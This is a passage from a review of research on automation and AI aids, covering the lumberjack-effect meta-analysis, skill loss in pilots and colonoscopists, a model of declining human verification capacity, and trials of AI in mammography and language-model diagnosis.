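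Automation can also be better by doing more of the work. As the degree of automation rises, people are expected to do better while the system works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base this claim on their meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

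| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Kendall's tau measures how consistently two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares working by hand with three aids, each more automated than the last. Those four conditions form six pairs. If people do better with more automation in five pairs and worse in one, then:

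τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A tau of 1 means more automation was always better, and −1 means always worse. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.51 means people did better with more automation in about 75 per cent of pairs, and −0.34 means they did better in about 33 per cent.

Ties were common in the meta-analysis because the researchers treated two conditions as equal unless the difference was statistically significant. The values therefore have the same weaknesses as Wickens and Dixon's scores, which tend towards zero in small experiments and ignore the size of an effect.

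The results overall support the trade-off, but they show its costs less consistently than its benefits. Five of the nine experiments that measured manual performance after a breakdown found that people did worse when more had been automated. Five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The trade-off looked strongest when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing an action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who have to choose an action themselves keep thinking about the system's state, and so know more about it when they take over.

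The figure of −0.90 warrants caution because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin research group ran both. The average tau across the other seven experiments that measured it was only −0.17.

Manzey and colleagues ran one of those two experiments, with 56 engineering students and the life-support task. A control group dealt with faults by hand, and the other students had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student approved it. Students did better with an aid while it worked. When they had to work by hand again, the problems appeared only among those whose aid had carried out the repairs. In this experiment, the important step was from recommending an action to performing it, one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests.

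The case for the earlier boundary is stronger when aids give wrong advice instead of breaking down. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid recommended a response. Many pilots followed the wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

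In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, people coped better after their aid broke down completely if it had been acting automatically unless they vetoed it. These people had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because they had only a limited time to object. The time limit and practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a high degree of automation does less harm when the design gives people a reason to keep checking.

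A designer who expects people to take over in an emergency therefore has some reason to leave the choice of action to them. But they will probably do the routine work less well as a result, and routine work is most of the job. The meta-analysis found no intermediate degree of automation that avoided this trade-off.

### Do the results apply to trained crews?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students learning an unfamiliar task. Jamieson and Skraaning studied the trade-off in professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computer that guided them through the procedure. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

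The crews handled the fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question why advice to designers is still tied to a model whose predictive value is doubtful.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. They objected mainly that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computer guiding the crew still worked. More help from a working computer might well make a plant fault easier to handle. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators said after each scenario how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Wickens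 and his co-authors thought this deserved more weight.

The small number of crews is another problem. If eight crews each try two conditions, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference between conditions only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences for each crew. This experiment would probably have missed a smaller effect, which could still matter in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small, but their data cannot distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.

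Their result is still useful to a designer. It gives no sign that guiding a crew through a procedure with a working computer makes them worse at dealing with a broken valve. It does not show what the crew would do if the computer skipped a step or went blank. Accidents such as Air France 447 show that experienced crews can lose track of what is happening when automation disconnects, but they don't show how often this happens.

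### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Bainbridge expected people to lose skills that automation had taken over, and research on pilots gives her some support. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite simulator tests by Casner and colleagues on airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had lost less of their ability to control the aircraft than of the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Research on other kinds of work has also found that, without practice, people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones.

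This matters for training because a pilot who still lands smoothly by hand may seem well practised but be slow to work out which instrument is wrong. The Air France 447 crew handled the aircraft badly, but they also never recognised that it had stalled, and practising smooth landings would not have helped them recognise it.

Recent practice seems to protect manual skill better than long experience does. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is consistent with skills fading without use, but the study did not assign pilots to practise more or less, and pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, such as the routes and aircraft they fly.

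### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether colonoscopies done without the software changed after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it.

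| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients out of every 100 after the software arrived than before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

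The difference is probably too large to be chance, but something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, and the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway (regression to the mean).

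The figure for colonoscopies with AI is another reason for doubt. A randomised trial of the same software found that it raised detection by about 20 per cent. Doctors who found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients without the software should therefore have found them in about 34 per cent with it, but they found them in only 25.3 per cent. Either the doctors had become less effective even with the software on, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

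If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more likely mechanism than loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argued that ordinary drift could not explain the result, because the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. For the same reason, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. The researchers suggested that doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. That would be a problem of attention, which could be reversed much faster than a loss of skill.

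The consequences for patients are also uncertain. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and found 6 cancers before the introduction and 8 after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the measured fall in detection was mostly in less advanced growths.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

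| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' ages. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

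The two studies also measured different effects, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the software, since it did not help them.

Neither explanation accounts for a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors in the study also alternated between working with and without AI, which the hospital installed in half of its examination rooms. The researchers compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. However, the doctors may have improved through ordinary experience in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the researchers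 wrote that studies of the question differed too much to support firm conclusions.

AI might even help beginners to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in just one study, the Polish one. So far, the Polish study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes it.

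### How a better checker can lead to weaker backup

Skill can also decline because an organisation sensibly decides to stop paying for it. Gan and Gan modelled this decision mathematically. In their model, an organisation has to detect errors, for example in changes to important software. It has an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and staff who can look for errors themselves. Staff lose skill over time unless the organisation pays for training or lets them keep doing some of the work by hand. The organisation chooses the amount of training and manual work that minimises its total costs, including the full harm from errors that get through.

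The model combines the sensitivity (d') of the staff and the checker in the same way as for the ideal inspector and her aid. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share of errors they detect equals the share of a standard normal curve that lies below their combined d' minus 1.645. The checker's d' ranges from 1.5 for the weakest to 4 for the best.

Suppose that training would raise the staff's own d' from 1 to 1.5. The benefit depends heavily on the checker beside them:

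| Checker | Errors detected before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None working | 26% | 44% | 18 points |
| Weakest | 56% | 68% | 12 points |
| Best | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

In the model, an organisation with the best checker benefits from the training almost only when the checker is down, so it buys less training. This happens even though no one is complacent or misjudges the risk.

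Gan and Gan then calculated what each organisation would choose after a long period without interruptions, and what would happen when its checker stopped working.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

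When checkers fail, the organisation with the best one goes from missing fewer than 1 error in 100 to missing 78. People with no specific training would miss 87. The organisation starts retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods, but retraining doesn't correct the errors that got through in the meantime.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real organisation. They depend on Gan and Gan's assumptions about the cost of training, how fast skill fades and how long interruptions last, and on their assumption that human skill and a good checker largely substitute for each other. Some tools are instead most useful to an expert who can interpret their output, and buying a better tool of that kind could be a reason to train people more.

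Even in the model, the better checker reduces total harm. Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41 per cent of errors, compared with 23 per cent for the other.

That advantage depends on errors being equally common at all times. The checkers in this comparison are down for a fifth of the time. If the staff's skills stayed the same but more than about 40 per cent of errors occurred during those periods, the organisation with the best checker would miss more errors overall. This could happen if a major software update both introduced faults and stopped the checker from working. On the Royal Majesty, the failure of the GPS and the error in the ship's position were the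 same event.

### Training on failures and required practice

The most direct way to reduce inattention is to let people see the system fail before they depend on it. In the life-support experiments, participants who saw a wrong diagnosis during training were more likely to check later ones. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, which suggests that a few well-chosen failures could help.

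None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this training, so they cannot show whether it would help people cope when a highly automated system fails. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts. That finding is compatible with the evidence for this training if the training makes people check more often but not every time. The training also cannot help someone who looks at the right reading but fails to take it in.

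Another remedy is to hand the task back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that this can prevent complacency. It could also slow the loss of skill, since a pilot who flies part of each trip by hand keeps practising.

Some regulators require practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

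Some of these rules match the skills needed in an emergency more closely than others. Three landings do not teach a pilot to recover from unreliable airspeed at 35,000 feet, and an operator can spend seven shifts watching a plant run itself. The annual test and simulated emergencies are better suited because they make the operator do what the automation normally does. Gan and Gan cite no comparison of accident rates with and without such rules, so the case for them rests mainly on evidence that unused skills fade.

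Voluntary practice is harder to monitor. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency would have difficulty determining how often pilots did so. The FAA therefore had no good way to judge whether its advice had worked.

Practice without the aid can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 when they used AI. If they did one colonoscopy in five without it to stay in practice, they would find polyps in roughly 1.5 fewer patients per 100 overall. That may be worthwhile if the AI often fails or the doctors lose skill quickly, but the trial found no sign that the doctors lost skill quickly. Simulators avoid this harm to patients, provided that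 they include the kinds of case a doctor will meet.

An organisation also has to start training before the system fails. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. Staff who are just good enough when the system fails will be too weak a month later. To remain good enough for all the decisions they face before the training takes effect, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required capability. They would need less extra capability if they practised during the outage.

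If staff are not skilled enough to cope with a failure, the organisation can change how it works until they are. It can postpone decisions, or tell reviewers to hold back anything slightly suspicious. In Gan and Gan's model, accepting false alarms in 20 per cent of harmless cases instead of 5 per cent raises the detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent when the best checker first fails. This needs no extra skill, but someone has to deal with four times as many false alarms while the system is down.

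All of these choices require knowing how well people perform without the automation, which few organisations can learn from ordinary work. Gan and Gan recommend testing staff on new cases with the checker switched off, and planting known errors if natural ones are too rare. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure d' to within about 0.5, which is enough to distinguish the strongest staff in the model, with a d' of 2.3, from the weakest, with a d' of 0.85. It would not detect a gradual decline from one test to the next unless the organisation combined many people's results or waited longer between tests.

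## Do imperfect AI aids help doctors?

AI software helped radiologists find more breast cancers in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. In other studies, doctors gained little from AI, or its wrong advice led them to do worse than they would have alone. Medicine is a good field for measuring these effects because researchers can randomly assign patients or cases to doctors with or without AI and later check who was right.

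### Why early cancer-detection software disappointed

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) has been available since 1998. A radiologist was supposed to read the images first, then display the marks, check for anything overlooked, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues review conflicting studies of this software. In several, radiologists found significantly more cancers with it. Others showed almost no effect. One of the largest, published by Fenton and colleagues in 2007, covered more than 200,000 women at 43 centres over four years. Radiologists in that study were less accurate with the software. They recalled more women and ordered more biopsies, but found hardly any more cancers.

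One reason was the number of false marks. In one study, a leading product made about two marks per woman. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, a radiologist would see about 2,000 marks for every 5 cancers.

The software also had opposite effects on different readers and cancers, which cancelled out in the average. In a British study, 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the software. Overall, it made no significant difference. Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the results and found that readers were more likely to detect a cancer if the software marked it and less likely if it did not. The software seemed to help less able readers with fairly easy cancers and to harm the most able readers on difficult ones. A study's result could therefore depend on its mix of readers and cancers.

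The benefit was further limited because the software tended to mark cancers that readers would have found without it and to miss the ones they would have missed.

Alberdi and colleagues then tested readers on a set that included many cancers the software had missed. Twenty readers who used the software recalled 61 per cent of the women with cancer, while a similar group without it recalled 73 per cent. When the software had left no marks on a mammogram showing cancer, readers using it recalled 33 per cent of the women, compared with 54 per cent for the other group. The two groups may have differed in skill, but that would not easily explain why the gap was widest for these unmarked mammograms.

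When most marks are false, the absence of marks can be more informative than their presence, so the readers were not necessarily careless. Some readers also used the marks to settle doubtful cases, despite the warning on the product's label not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it.

Reading the images first does not fully prevent this. A reader who knows the marks are coming may let a doubtful area pass at first, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If the area is cancer and the software doesn't mark it, she misses it, even though she never changed her first judgment.

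### What wrong advice does

Newer AI systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of images, whereas older software looked for features its designers specified. Better accuracy means fewer wrong suggestions, but doctors still have to notice the ones that remain.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

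| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70 per cent of the last 40 mammograms. The two less experienced groups did worse because they rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

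These figures do not show how much harm an AI system does in a clinic. The researchers invented the system and chose its errors, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patients. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment did not test the radiologists without AI advice. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent compares their results with right advice to their results with wrong advice, and they might have misjudged some of the mammograms in the wrong-advice group without any advice.

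In a smaller study that did include an unaided comparison, ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI marks. When they worked alone, they detected a median of 71 per cent of the cancers the AI had missed, but with the AI they detected a median of only 39 per cent. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that this was because readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so readers in a clinic would face this problem less often.

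*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. If so, someone who is right half the time alone would be right 91 per cent of the time with correct advice.

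Bad advice from people can be as harmful as bad advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Trials of AI in cancer screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the AI group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

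*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's final results. The table combines them with the earlier ones and with the false-positive rates reported by RACGP, an Australian doctors' organisation.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
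| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women with a false positive | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | – |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, because the confidence interval ran from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. That range only just met the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the number of these cancers by more than 20 per cent.

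Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused noticeable symptoms within two years. Some would have become harder to treat by the next screening, while others might never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they did not need.

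MASAI tested a whole way of organising screening, which found more cancers with far less work, even counting any harm from the AI's wrong advice. The trial cannot separate the benefit of the AI's marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest examinations to two radiologists, or show whether an individual radiologist reads better with AI than without it.

Other studies suggest the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined research published up to the end of 2025. In three trials that were either randomised or compared two ways of reading the same mammograms, AI increased cancer detection by 13 per cent on average, but the confidence interval ran from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise. Five non-randomised studies gave a more precise estimate of 22 per cent (8 to 37 per cent),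 although differences between the groups of women or clinics may have inflated it. Recall rates barely changed. AI working alone varied so much in accuracy between studies that the researchers advised every screening programme to test a system locally before using it.

A screening programme can also choose whether to use AI to find more cancers, to save work, or to do some of both. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a non-randomised study of several ways to use AI. When AI triggered an additional human reading, radiologists found more cancers, but workload rose by 6 per cent and recalls by 11 per cent. The researchers calculated that using AI as the second reader for some examinations would have cut workload by 44 per cent and recalls by 6 per cent, but missed one cancer. A more cautious version would have cut workload by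 37 per cent and missed no cancer that routine screening had found.

The AI may still miss the same cancers that radiologists miss. In past examinations, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of those that came to light later. A newer version raised the first figure to 94 per cent and left the second unchanged. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at screening, but the upgrade still mainly improved the AI's scores for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

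England began a larger randomised trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women to be involved over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three groups: two human readers, one human reader with AI as the second, and AI used to determine how many people should read each mammogram. The trial should show whether the Swedish result holds in another country and with other AI products.

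AI has also helped in randomised trials of colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. Most of the extra growths found in the first trial were less than 10 millimetres across, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer. The Polish and Norwegian studies examined whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, which would reduce the benefit if they later had to work without it.

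Despite these successes, some medical AI in use may not be good enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the system caught a third of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot easily discover these error rates.

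### Language models that suggest diagnoses

When screening software marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can check it by looking. A diagnosis suggested by a language model is harder to check, because the doctor may have to work through the whole case again. Trials of language models have had more mixed results than trials of screening software.

In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent.

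Less experienced doctors may gain more from AI aids. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases each of rare blood diseases. The physicians made a diagnosis alone, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from a language model, and revised it again after seeing the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve or got worse. Because the unaided diagnosis always came first, part of the improvement could have come from a second look at the case.

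Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a language model as an assistant to doctors during live conversations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient played by another language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, doctors had no assistant and no reference sources. They could submit up to three diagnoses.

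| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Average length of consultation | 364 seconds | 329 seconds |

Adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the improvement in the first row was 12.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in the first diagnosis could be due to chance. The comparison probably favours the AI, since doctors in a real clinic can look things up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

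Doctors seemed to do 44 points better with the AI on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. But the researchers classified cases by how often unaided doctors in the same study had failed on them, and each case had an average of only three unaided attempts. Some cases would look hard or easy by chance, and regression to the mean would then exaggerate the benefit in hard cases and the harm in easy ones.

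The study also shows why it matters to compare aided doctors with unaided ones when measuring automation bias. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same wrong diagnosis first in 57 per cent of consultations, compared with 40 per cent for doctors who could not see it. In many of the consultations where doctors seemed to follow the AI, they might therefore have made the same mistake without it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

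### When do the gains and losses cancel?

The Madrid results allow a rough estimate of how accurate such an assistant has to be. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, even when the doctor could not see them, so we can compare aided and unaided doctors both when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong. The figures below come from Cusacovich and colleagues' counts and cover only the doctor's first diagnosis.

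| | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | +17.6 points |
| AI was wrong | 6 of 51 (11.8%) | 14 of 47 (29.8%) | −18.0 points |

Let a be the AI's accuracy, G the gain when it is right and L the loss when it is wrong. Then:

average effect = a × G − (1 − a) × L

The AI's average effect is zero when its accuracy is a = L / (G + L), where G is the gain when it is right and L is the loss when it is wrong. Here that is 18.0 / (17.6 + 18.0), or about 51 per cent. The AI was right in 162 of the 260 consultations, or 62 per cent, so its average effect is 0.62 × 17.6 − 0.38 × 18.0, a gain of about 4 percentage points.

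The estimate is very uncertain because the counts are small. Allowing for chance, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. It also changes if the gain or the loss changes:

| Situation | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid consultations | 17.6 points | 18.0 points | 51% |
| A new design halves the loss | 17.6 points | 9.0 points | 34% |
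| An expert who gains little but is misled as often | 5.0 points | 18.0 points | 78% |

The calculation counts every diagnosis equally. If losing a correct diagnosis did twice as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even point in Madrid would rise to 67 per cent, and an AI that was right 62 per cent of the time would do more harm than good.

The same arithmetic helps to explain how AI can mislead readers badly in an experiment and still improve a screening programme. Suppose that readers detect 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that an AI misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI misses 10 per cent of cancers, it must raise detection of the other 90 per cent by 3.6 points for readers to find as many cancers as they would without it. If it misses 30 per cent, it must raise detection of the rest by about 14 points.

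### Which changes to the interface reduced the loss?

The way an AI presents a diagnosis can affect how often doctors follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

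| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice less than half as often as those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, while a list of five may have looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of anything else.

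However, radiologists who saw only a plain answer rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The evidence for being careful with ranked lists is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning protects doctors from errors. GPT-4 was more accurate when it gave its reasoning, which explains part of that group's advantage. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant in cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The rates for following wrong advice are based on only four to seven cases in each format.

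Researchers disagree about when an AI should give its advice. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method in which trainees must explain their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which should make it easier to notice a disagreement. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Asking for the doctor's opinion first may therefore reduce both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. The better order would again depend on how often the AI is right.

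Other proposed remedies have less support. According to RSNA, a radiology society, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these. Training alone is unlikely to be enough. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given wrong advice in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no group without the course, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

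When software marks possible abnormalities on medical images, making the marks more accurate can also help doctors read the unmarked areas. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven radiologists read mammograms with no marks and with four sets of marks of varying accuracy. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas too. Reducing false marks may therefore help radiologists find cancers that the software misses, as long as it does not make the software miss many more.

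## Does human checking help when the AI is better than the person?

Wickens and Dixon asked whether people do better with an aid than alone. Once an AI does a task better than the person, its owner can also let it work by itself. A human check is then worth having only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

AI already outperforms people on some medical tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard simulated cases, it reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that in an earlier version of the research, the cases were extreme and the physicians were generalists. Specialists would probably narrow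 the gap.

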